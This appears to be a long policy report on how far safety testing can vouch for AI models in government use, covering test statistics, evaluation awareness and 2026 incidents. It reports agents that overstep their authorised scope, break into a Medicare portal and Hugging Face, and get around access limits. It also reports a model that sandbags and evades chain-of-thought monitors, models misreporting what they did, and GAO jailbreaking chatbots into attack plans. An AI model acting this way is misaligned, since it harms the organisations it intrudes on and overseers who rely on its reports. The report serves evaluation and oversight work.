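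A model that passes all 30,000 tasks in a test could still fail up to 3,000 times in 30 million uses. To be confident of no more than about three failures, testers would have to run 30 million trials without a failure, one for every real use. Testing alone therefore can't establish that a very widely used model will almost never fail.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that safety benchmarks are not worthless. Of the eight widely used test sets Kaur examined, seven were large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none was large enough to rule out 1 in 1,000. A perfect score on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 174. This is useful for common failures, such as helping with a simple scam, but nearly useless for a failure that might happen once in 100,000 requests.

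The 95% standard is also only a convention. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the regulator initially thought failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 were equally likely, they would want about 92,000 trials without a failure before accepting the lower rate.

Buyers often can't do this arithmetic because developers leave out the numbers. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may be rounded. In one Gemini report, the model had five to 30 attempts at each challenge and needed only one success, so the number of challenges was not the number of trials.

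### When the formula's conditions fail

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Test writers often break the first condition by rewording a small set of questions to make a large one. Suppose 30,000 prompts come from 1,200 questions, each in 25 versions, and results for versions of the same question are slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1). Under the standard correction that Kaur uses, the 30,000 prompts are equivalent to only about 8,800 independent trials, enough to rule out a rate of roughly 1 in 2,900.

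Anthropic tested Claude 2, a model from 2023, by drawing five answers to each of 328 prompts, and reported that four of the prompts had produced a harmful answer. For one of the four, the model went wrong in about half its answers. Readers can't work out from the count of prompts how often a user would get a bad answer.

Unrepresentative tests are a bigger problem because running more trials doesn't fix them. Suppose the dam agency tests its model on 30,000 past reports, all about concrete dams, and finds no errors. If 2% of its future reports are about earth dams and the model gets half of those wrong, its real failure rate will be about 1 in 100. The test was large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but only for concrete dams.

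Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 requests people sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This is partly by design, since the benchmarks imitate people trying to misuse a model, which most users aren't doing. But it means that even a perfect score is very weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary work.

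Hostile users break the formula in a different way, because they choose their prompts instead of sending them at random. They keep trying until one works, then reuse it. If one hidden instruction in 10,000 makes a model leak a file, an attacker who tries 1,000 a day will probably find one within a couple of weeks. After that, the attacker may be able to cause the leak nearly every time.

Skilled testers can use the same method to their advantage. Suppose a team of attackers would break an unsafe model in nine campaigns out of ten but a safe one in only one out of ten. If the model had a 50% chance of being unsafe beforehand, one failed campaign would lower that to 10%, and a second independent one to about 1%. Kaur calculates that a benchmark could need thousands of prompts to provide as much evidence as one such campaign.

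Those success rates are Kaur's hypothetical examples. To estimate the first, a laboratory has to let the team attack a model it knows is unsafe, and Kaur found that developers almost never report the results of such tests. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team sends, because each prompt depends on the result of the previous one.

Finally, all copies of a model share its flaws. Many users can therefore go wrong at once, as banks can when they rely on the same model, even if the test's average failure rate was right. Shared flaws also make it less useful to have a second copy of the model check the first, which is a common safeguard. If each copy independently missed one error in 100, only one in 10,000 would get past both, but if they miss the same errors, one in 100 still gets through.

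### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of anti-deception principles before acting. In tests, one of them, o3, took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

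But the trained models also remarked more often that they might be in a test. Inserting such remarks into a model's reasoning or removing them changed the rate of covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises the possibility that part of the improvement came from the models' awareness of the test rather than from better behaviour in general. The training may still have helped a great deal, but the drop from 13% to 0.4% can't show how much it helped in real use.

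Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking models directly. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), models read transcripts from tests and from real use and estimated how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the four open-source models rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The leading commercial models also did well above chance. This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not that they normally think about whether they are being tested.

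The other common method is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks about testing, and it usually gives much lower figures. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models made such remarks less than 5% of the time in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in tests of whether models exploit loopholes. Claude Opus 4.7 made such remarks in about 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's tests. All these figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so.

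*SayDo* (2026), a set of dangerous tasks in which models control a simulated robot, provides the most direct comparison. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a downloadable Chinese model, behaved unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. If it suspected a test half the time during testing and never in real use, the test would show an unsafe rate of about 32%, while the real rate would be 39%.

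Even this may exaggerate the effect, because an obviously dangerous task both looks more like a test and is easier to refuse. Suspicion and safe behaviour could therefore occur together without one causing the other. In one episode, the model wrote that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then poured the substance anyway. Another 2026 study, by Knecht and colleagues, inserted and removed remarks voicing such suspicion in downloadable models and found at most small effects on their answers.

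The evidence so far suggests that awareness of being tested changes some models' behaviour in some tests, by an amount nobody can predict well. This is still a serious problem for a buyer, because a larger test won't correct it. If a model behaves well mainly when it suspects a test, 30,000 clean trials that all look like tests are hardly better evidence than 300. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often.

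Testers can reduce the problem by using real work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). An agency could build a similar test from its own past cases, and would know better than OpenAI which mistakes matter.

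### Reading a model's reasoning

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Developers use other models to search it for signs of deception. This can reveal problems that don't appear in the final answer. For example, a model might write in its reasoning that it skipped a step, then report that it completed the task.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning became less dependable in 2026. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it disclosed that the model had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities without the monitors noticing, and sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage.

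OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol overall. A model may break fewer rules and still be better at hiding its violations. A chain of thought that shows no violations is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour from Astra than from Sol, and OpenAI says the results show the need for other ways of checking.

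Buyers are in a worse position than developers because they often can't read a model's reasoning. In *SayDo*, the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely to support firm conclusions, and Claude Fable 5.2 provided only summaries. An agency that uses these models through an ordinary commercial connection would probably have the same problem.

### Language models in simulated wars

The public research closest to Maven tests language models in fictional conflicts. An early study by Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China war game. Later studies used newer models and looked more closely at what changes their choices.

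In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that meant giving something up, even when it was losing.

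GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed. Still, a tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have badly underestimated how often GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons, and how often it won, in games with one.

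Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used multiple-choice questions instead. The researchers are from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, and to use them in fewer than 2%.

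Nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's games but in under 2% of Jensen and colleagues' responses. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure counts whole games, while the other counts single responses. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices in each. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would contain at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the design of Payne's study, in which models faced an opponent who could threaten or betray them over many turns, and the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a single figure for how readily it uses nuclear weapons would mean very little.

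Jensen and colleagues' results on consistency may be more relevant to a buyer. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses.

The language a model reasons in can also affect what it recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which only one of two invented countries had nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A refusal in a safety test is therefore not good evidence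 of what a model will do in planning software that presents the decision differently.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied which targets models chose in 90 simulations of an air war. In each simulation, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 played all six countries for 14 turns. A country could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. At least one country struck a purely civilian target in about 17% of the Gemini runs, a third of the GPT-4o runs and two thirds of the Llama runs.

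These figures are high partly because the runs are long. Six countries taking three actions per turn for 14 turns could take 252 actions in a run. Llama's average of 3.5 civilian strikes per run would then be about 1.4% of its actions, and Gemini's average of 0.9 would be less than 0.4%. A failure that looks rare in a test of single decisions can therefore become likely over a campaign.

### A game is not a deployment

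Nobody has publicly proposed letting a language model command a country. In Maven, a model might summarise reports or draft a proposal for an officer, using real documents and instructions that outsiders haven't seen. Payne describes his scenarios as "deliberately artificial", and Drinkall says his results don't predict how models adapted for the military would behave. Neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues put the same questions to human officers, who might disagree with one another just as often. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time, so the original options probably forced some answers.

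The objection is right about the numbers, since these studies don't establish that Maven proposes civilian targets in a sixth of operations, or in any other particular share. It is much less convincing against the finding that models' recommendations can change with a deadline, a translation or a second attempt at the same question. There is no obvious reason why that instability would disappear when a model writes a summary for an officer instead of playing a president, and targeting offices also work to deadlines.

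The Pentagon could answer this question for its own systems. It could give Maven's model the same intelligence reports 20 times, vary the wording and the time limit, and see whether the ranking of targets changed. The test wouldn't require knowing the correct ranking, because a model that gives different rankings from the same evidence can't be right each time. Jensen and colleagues likewise recommend testing each system in the configuration its users will have.

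### Tests that catch failures

The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio and written with more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests and in use. It concludes that tests before deployment don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be, and that models have become better at telling tests from real use. Buyers need to know which safety claims based on tests still hold in use, and *The Evaluation Differential* criticises the report for not explaining how to decide this.

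Tests give stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A model that suspects it is being tested may follow the rules for that reason, but if it breaks one anyway, the violation can't be dismissed as good behaviour put on for the test. Tests can be useful in this way without predicting the exact failure rate.

Internal tests led OpenAI to stop the release of a frontier model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex the following month. In the tests, the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai,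 2026).

The model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, which OpenAI had wanted. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that balancing the two was hard, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. An agent that pushes past every obstacle will sometimes push past deliberate restrictions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI plans to find the cause and retrain later versions from the same base model.

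This is strong evidence that tests can catch dangerous behaviour and that a developer will sometimes act on the results, even to its own disadvantage. It also confirms that a newer version can be worse than its predecessor. But the failures OpenAI caught were probably fairly common. Kaur calculated that it takes about 3,700 prompts per model to reliably distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. If GPT-6.1 Astra had broken its limits once in 100,000 tasks, OpenAI would very likely have released it.

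Different tests of the same model can also give conflicting results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version it did release, was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But when the UK AI Security Institute tested both models in simulated cyber operations, Astra completed attacks through other companies' software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had authorised these attacks, and in some tests the instructions allowed only targets on a list, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

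OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during the British tests, and most Codex tasks are not cyber operations. Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol, so it may have completed attacks that Sol would have attempted and failed. The institute added that the models might have behaved differently because they recognised a simulation. This could have made Astra look worse, since it sometimes justified an attack as harmless. OpenAI's result is more relevant to a buyer who wants Astra to tidy up software, while the institute's is a reason for concern for one who wants it to defend a network.

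### What organisations can validate today

A test can establish a useful error rate if the inputs come from the organisation's own records, a person can check each answer quickly, and an error in about 1 in 100 cases is tolerable. Testers then need roughly 300 trials without an error, compared with 30,000 if only 1 error in 10,000 is tolerable. If a few errors occur, testers need more trials to rule out the same rate, but they also learn where the model goes wrong. Repeating a 300-case test for a new version every 30 days requires an average of only ten checks a day.

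| Use | What a test can establish now | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting complaints into fixed categories | A reliable error rate | Staff have already sorted thousands of old ones |
| Copying figures from a standard form | A reliable error rate | A person can compare each figure with the form |
| Searching technical documents | The share of relevant documents it finds | Engineers can prepare questions with known answers |
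| Drafting clinical notes | The rate of common errors | Rare but deadly omissions need far larger samples |
| Ranking military targets | Whether rankings are consistent | The true answer is often unknown, and enemies try to deceive |
| Acting across many systems as an agent | Common rule-breaking | It can do too many things to test, and attackers can send it instructions |

The first two uses are easier to test because they restrict a general-purpose model to a much simpler task. If the software around the model accepts only one of 12 complaint categories as an answer, a hidden instruction in a complaint can at worst put that complaint in the wrong category. The model may still be able to write malware, but the software would reject it. An organisation can often make a use testable by limiting what the model's answer can do.

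The same kind of test would suit software that searches a nuclear plant's documents. Engineers at Diablo Canyon could choose 300 past questions for which they know every relevant document and count how many of those documents the software misses. This would measure the most worrying failure, in which a search finds four of five relevant documents.

Clinical notes are harder to test, but checking a random sample could still show roughly how often serious errors occur. If a chatbot makes a serious error in one note in 100, a sample of 300 notes would contain about three such errors. A clinician who spent ten minutes comparing each note with a recording of the appointment could check the sample in 50 hours. This would have given the Department of Veterans Affairs the basic error rate that its inspectors found missing, although the sample would be far too small to rule out an error that kills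 one patient in 100,000.

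## What have failures since deployment shown?

Mistakes in real use can show an organisation what its tests missed, if somebody notices them. Public reports describe three different kinds of failure. Some public bodies got bad output from models they had chosen to use. Developers lost control of their own agents, which entered other organisations' systems. Outside testers got harmful information from the commercial products that governments buy. Only the bad output is direct evidence of how a government deployment turned out, though news coverage often treats all three as one story about AI going wrong.

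### Bad output in government use

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations and other errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Lawyers spotted the errors within about three weeks, since the losing side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to check the ruling closely. Both judges then tightened their checks on drafts.

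Errors lasted longer where nobody had such a motive. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, used a general-purpose language model to find contracts that VA could cancel. In June, ProPublica reported that the model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth about $35,000. Sorting the list by value would have revealed the repeated figure. VA cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list. It said that staff had reviewed the decisions, so it is unknown how many cancellations resulted from the model's mistakes.

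In Britain, West Midlands Police used Microsoft's Copilot while preparing advice on whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a football match in Birmingham. Copilot produced a false reference to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, and the police included it in their evidence. The local safety group barred the supporters in October 2025. The chief constable at first told MPs that the error came from a Google search, and corrected this only in January 2026, days before he retired. The evidence had other faults, so the ban can't be attributed to Copilot's error alone.

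Faults found after deployment are not always fixed. In March 2024, The Markup reported that New York City's chatbot for business owners, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The city added warnings but kept the chatbot running. Almost two years later, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

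These cases came to light because lawyers, journalists or MPs examined the output, so they are a poor guide to how many failures there have been. They suggest that faults are found early and with little harm when a skilled reader has a reason to look for them. Clinical notes rarely get such a reader, because the next doctor is reading to treat the patient rather than to find errors.

Staff complaints are weaker evidence. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* (2026), some officials doubted the results from GenAI.mil because of invented facts, bias and the handling of sensitive information. These doubts are reasonable, but they don't show that any particular wrong answer caused harm.

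### Grok's posts before the Pentagon contract

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on X, Musk's social network. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that xAI had released an update just before the posts began. xAI later blamed code around the model, not the model itself, and said the faulty code had been live for about 16 hours. The Pentagon announced its contract with xAI on 14 July, about a week after the posts.

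No government office was using the version of Grok that wrote the posts, so this was not a deployment failure. But the posts showed, at the time of purchase, that xAI could release a change to millions of people without catching an obvious fault. A buyer needs to know that if it will receive regular updates from the company. The posts are weak evidence of whether Grok could do tasks such as summarising a maintenance report.

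The fault had therefore appeared early and without harming the government, but officials still had to act on it. The Pentagon had probably chosen xAI before the posts, because defence contracts take months to arrange, but it gave no public sign of reconsidering. *Wired* reported that GSA, the civilian purchasing agency, dropped a planned deal with xAI after the posts, and that the White House told it in late August to bring the company back. GSA announced its offer for Grok the following month.

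In January 2026 Hegseth announced that GenAI.mil would include Grok. BGR noted that Musk was then facing a backlash because Grok had generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

### Developers' agents in other organisations' systems

The best-known failures of 2026 happened while OpenAI was training or testing its own agents, not in government deployments. In each case, the agents went beyond what the company had asked them to do.

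| Incident | Date in 2026 | Who noticed first | Public disclosure | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September | The agent read non-public files, and the agency took the portal offline |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 16 July | Agents broke into the company's live systems |
| US government websites | Summer | OpenAI and outside researchers, in later reviews | 25 September | Agents reposted public data, but agencies reported no access to non-public data |

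The Australian case has the most detailed public timeline, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards OpenAI normally puts on its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

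OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs and had recorded it internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It told ITPro that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). OpenAI sent the notice to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours.

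Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach, which its own systems had never flagged. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why they had not flagged it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and the agency rated the impact as low. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called it "relatively minor" and said the agent's visits to three other Australian sites seemed entirely normal. But according to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before turning to Medicare.

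The July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, was more serious. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. In August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it was still the most severe event the company had seen.

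A technology company learned of its breach within days, while a government agency learned of its own only when the intruder's developer emailed it almost three months later. The government's defences may have been much worse, but hundreds of agents attacking together are also far easier to notice than one agent reading files on a statistics site.

OpenAI disclosed the incidents involving US government websites on 25 September. Agents had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. In another case, they found developer keys, a kind of password for software, but used them only to gather public information. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) places the keys at the Department of Education,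 but *OpenAI спря обучението на нови модели след серия от инциденти*, a Bulgarian news report, places them at the Census Bureau.

Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI, separately found a failed attempt to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. It suspected OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that Transluce also found uncontrolled activity involving the Justice and Commerce departments and five state governments, but couldn't clearly trace some of it to OpenAI.

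OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models within hours of the disclosure. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI traced the pause to an event on 20 September in which an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, rather than to the government sites.

These incidents can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT misbehaves in a government office, but they are more relevant to agencies that plan to let AI agents take actions. The Medicare agent was doing an ordinary research task when it was refused, and it worked around the refusal. An agent inside an agency's network might do the same when denied a file its user has no right to see.

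Nobody is known to have been hurt in these incidents, which supports the view that early failures do little harm. But the harm in Australia was limited partly because the portal held only aggregate statistics. If the same agent had entered a database of patient records, the breach could have been very harmful and could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

The delays are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to learn from failures quickly. OpenAI could review its agents' past runs because it had kept records of them. VA can't identify which patient records a chatbot helped to write. An organisation that doesn't log what its AI systems do may never find some of their failures.

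### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 GAO investigators posed as ordinary customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to find out whether someone planning an attack could get useful help. GAO randomly assigned two products to a scenario about explosives and the other two to a scenario about the electrical grid. It obtained usable information from all four, in less than 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk (2026). GAO published the results on 18 November but withheld its prompts and didn't say which product gave which answers.

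All four products resisted GAO's prompts to some extent. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. The company said about a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third safer alternatives. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and said three fell short of its policies.

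All of GAO's attempts succeeded, though less than 1% of its prompts did (3 of 325). The result of the whole attempt matters more than the rate per prompt because a determined user needs only one success.

GAO made only one attempt per product, though, so it can't say how often such attempts succeed. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed about one time in 16. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparisons between products.

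Anthropic also objected that GAO hadn't measured how much the chatbots added to what a person could find with an internet search. This is an important gap. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of its work.

The information also contained mistakes. One product put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls, according to the Associated Press's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). GAO still judged the plans "largely viable" after consulting experts and visiting sites, although it didn't test every instruction.

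The results matter to agencies, which buy models from the same families. But GAO used public versions, which may have different safeguards from government ones, and it tested whether the products would refuse malicious requests. Agencies mostly need to know whether a model will do legitimate work correctly.

This fault had appeared by 2024, when US government testers got past Claude's safeguards. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) said that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. A small team needed less than half a day per product to find the fault, yet it was still there in 2026. Developers can repair a particular gap once someone shows it to them, but so far testers have kept finding others.

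The companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the model refused the ones that had led to the three bad responses. Nobody outside the company has verified this, and a real attacker would change the wording of the requests.

It is also unclear whether the companies would have caught a real attacker in time. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a mistake.

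### Hidden failures and famous ones

The public record probably misses many failures. Maven's military users work largely on classified networks, so a bad summary could lead to a bad decision without any outsider learning of it. Private companies have little reason to publicise embarrassing mistakes. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, which describes Australia's planned new rules, notes that developers could still decide whether to disclose breaches by their agents.

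Victims may also want to keep incidents quiet. While Services Australia was investigating the breach, its head of cybersecurity wrote in a text message that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent, according to Information Age. There can be good reasons for this, such as fixing a weakness before others hear of it. But the government made the breach public within a week, after OpenAI had begun to disclose other incidents.

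Press attention distorts the picture in the opposite direction, so someone who knew these models only from the news would probably overestimate how often they fail. A chatbot that calls itself "MechaHitler" makes headlines around the world, while routine work such as correctly summarising 10,000 documents goes unreported. The government rated the Medicare breach as low impact, yet the prime minister discussed it at a press conference in New York.

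OpenAI's review shows how hard it is to turn such stories into a rate. The company looked at billions of runs and, according to the Bulgarian report, notified dozens of website owners. If there were 100 incidents in two billion runs, the rate would be one in 20 million. But in many of those runs the agent may have had no internet access, and OpenAI could count only the incidents it recognised, so the true rate among agents that could reach outside websites might be far higher.

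These distortions don't cancel out, because they affect different kinds of failure. The public hears much more about offensive posts and break-ins, which are easy to recognise, than about plausible errors in routine documents, even though most government use is routine document work.

### How agencies responded

No US agency has publicly said that it paused or reduced its use of OpenAI's models because of the 2026 incidents, though an agency may have tightened its controls without announcing it. The Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil on 31 August, about seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and five days after METR published its findings. On 24 September Graham reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer had rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

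One argument for continuing is that the agents that broke into other systems were internal ones under test, while ChatGPT Mil is a separate product that had gone through months of security checks. But the incidents raised doubts about how well OpenAI supervises its models, and the Pentagon hasn't explained how it weighed them.

The government's order to drop Anthropic's models followed a dispute over military use, not a failure by Claude. GAO made no recommendations to agencies in the report on its covert tests, because it examined commercial products rather than government programmes. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the report, plans to devote one of her committee's first hearings of 2027 to AI safety.

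Australia went further, setting up a taskforce, ordering its cyber agencies to investigate and starting to move the portal's data to a better-protected site. The government also accepted every recommendation of a rapid review, including a duty on AI companies to report such incidents immediately and a regulator with power to test models independently and impose penalties. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The measures mainly regulate developers and don't require Australian agencies to stop using any model.

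## Is it reasonable to deploy first and test in use?

The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluated each new version of Claude that Anthropic supplied before approving it for operational use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Testers gave the model prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with people's. This account comes from Anthropic, and the government did not dispute it, but the order does not include the test results. The disagreement is therefore about how much an organisation should know about a model before people rely on it, and how much it can learn afterwards.

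### The case for going first

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, argued in 2023 that America's adversaries would not pause to debate the merits of military AI. Hegseth took the same view in his January 2026 strategy. If one army can search a day's intercepted messages in an hour and another needs a week, the slower army may lose people while it waits for better tests. The case for deploying first is even stronger in cyber defence, where a flaw that a model could have found stays open to attackers until the testing ends.

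OpenAI has argued since 2023 that laboratory tests can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so developers also have to learn from real use. For example, in 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic fixed the problem after it appeared.

Many early uses are also low-risk. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent and hadn't connected it to anything that could fire a weapon. People usually check the output too. Officials at California's grid operator said its staff, not the Genie software, would make the final decision. And a buyer can replace a model that performs poorly. Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that he had many other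 vendors.

These claims are most convincing together. Suppose the dam agency's inspectors write 1,000 reports a month, and a model saves half an hour on each but puts a serious mistake in ten of them. If inspectors catch nine of the ten, waiting three months for a full trial would prevent three uncaught mistakes but take up 1,500 more hours of inspectors' time. If each of those mistakes takes a day to fix, the agency should start now. It should wait if inspectors catch far fewer mistakes, if one mistake could flood a valley, or if the agency couldn't stop using the model after finding a problem.

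### Do rivals set the pace?

The Chinese military's attempts to buy DeepSeek-based systems support the claim that rivals won't wait. But an army doesn't gain much by fielding a model its officers can't trust. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in 2024 and found that Chinese defence experts had serious doubts about whether military AI would be reliable.

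Defenders of deploying first can answer that his review predates DeepSeek's breakthrough, and that the army that starts first will learn fastest. The second claim is plausible if the army counts its models' mistakes as carefully as it counts its users, but the Pentagon's public figures are almost all about users, speed and volume.

The argument also covers fewer cases than its supporters sometimes imply. Foreign rivals gain nothing if VA spends three months measuring how often a chatbot invents a symptom. A hospital or water company needs a different reason to hurry, such as a staff shortage, and should weigh that reason against the risk to its patients or customers.

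### Learning from real work without relying on it

Some faults appear only in use, but a test with 50 typical questions from the CDC's own staff would very likely have revealed the agency's problem in an afternoon, before deployment.

Hospitals sometimes run a "silent trial" of new software. The software processes real cases as they arrive, but staff work as before and don't see its output. Testers then compare that output with the staff's work. The dam agency could run its model this way for a season. If the model invented a crack in a draft, nobody would be harmed.

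A silent trial can't show how people behave once they begin to rely on a model. Defenders of early deployment are right that an organisation can learn this only by letting people use the model. Researchers already know more about this behaviour than about any other part of the problem.

### How well do people check?

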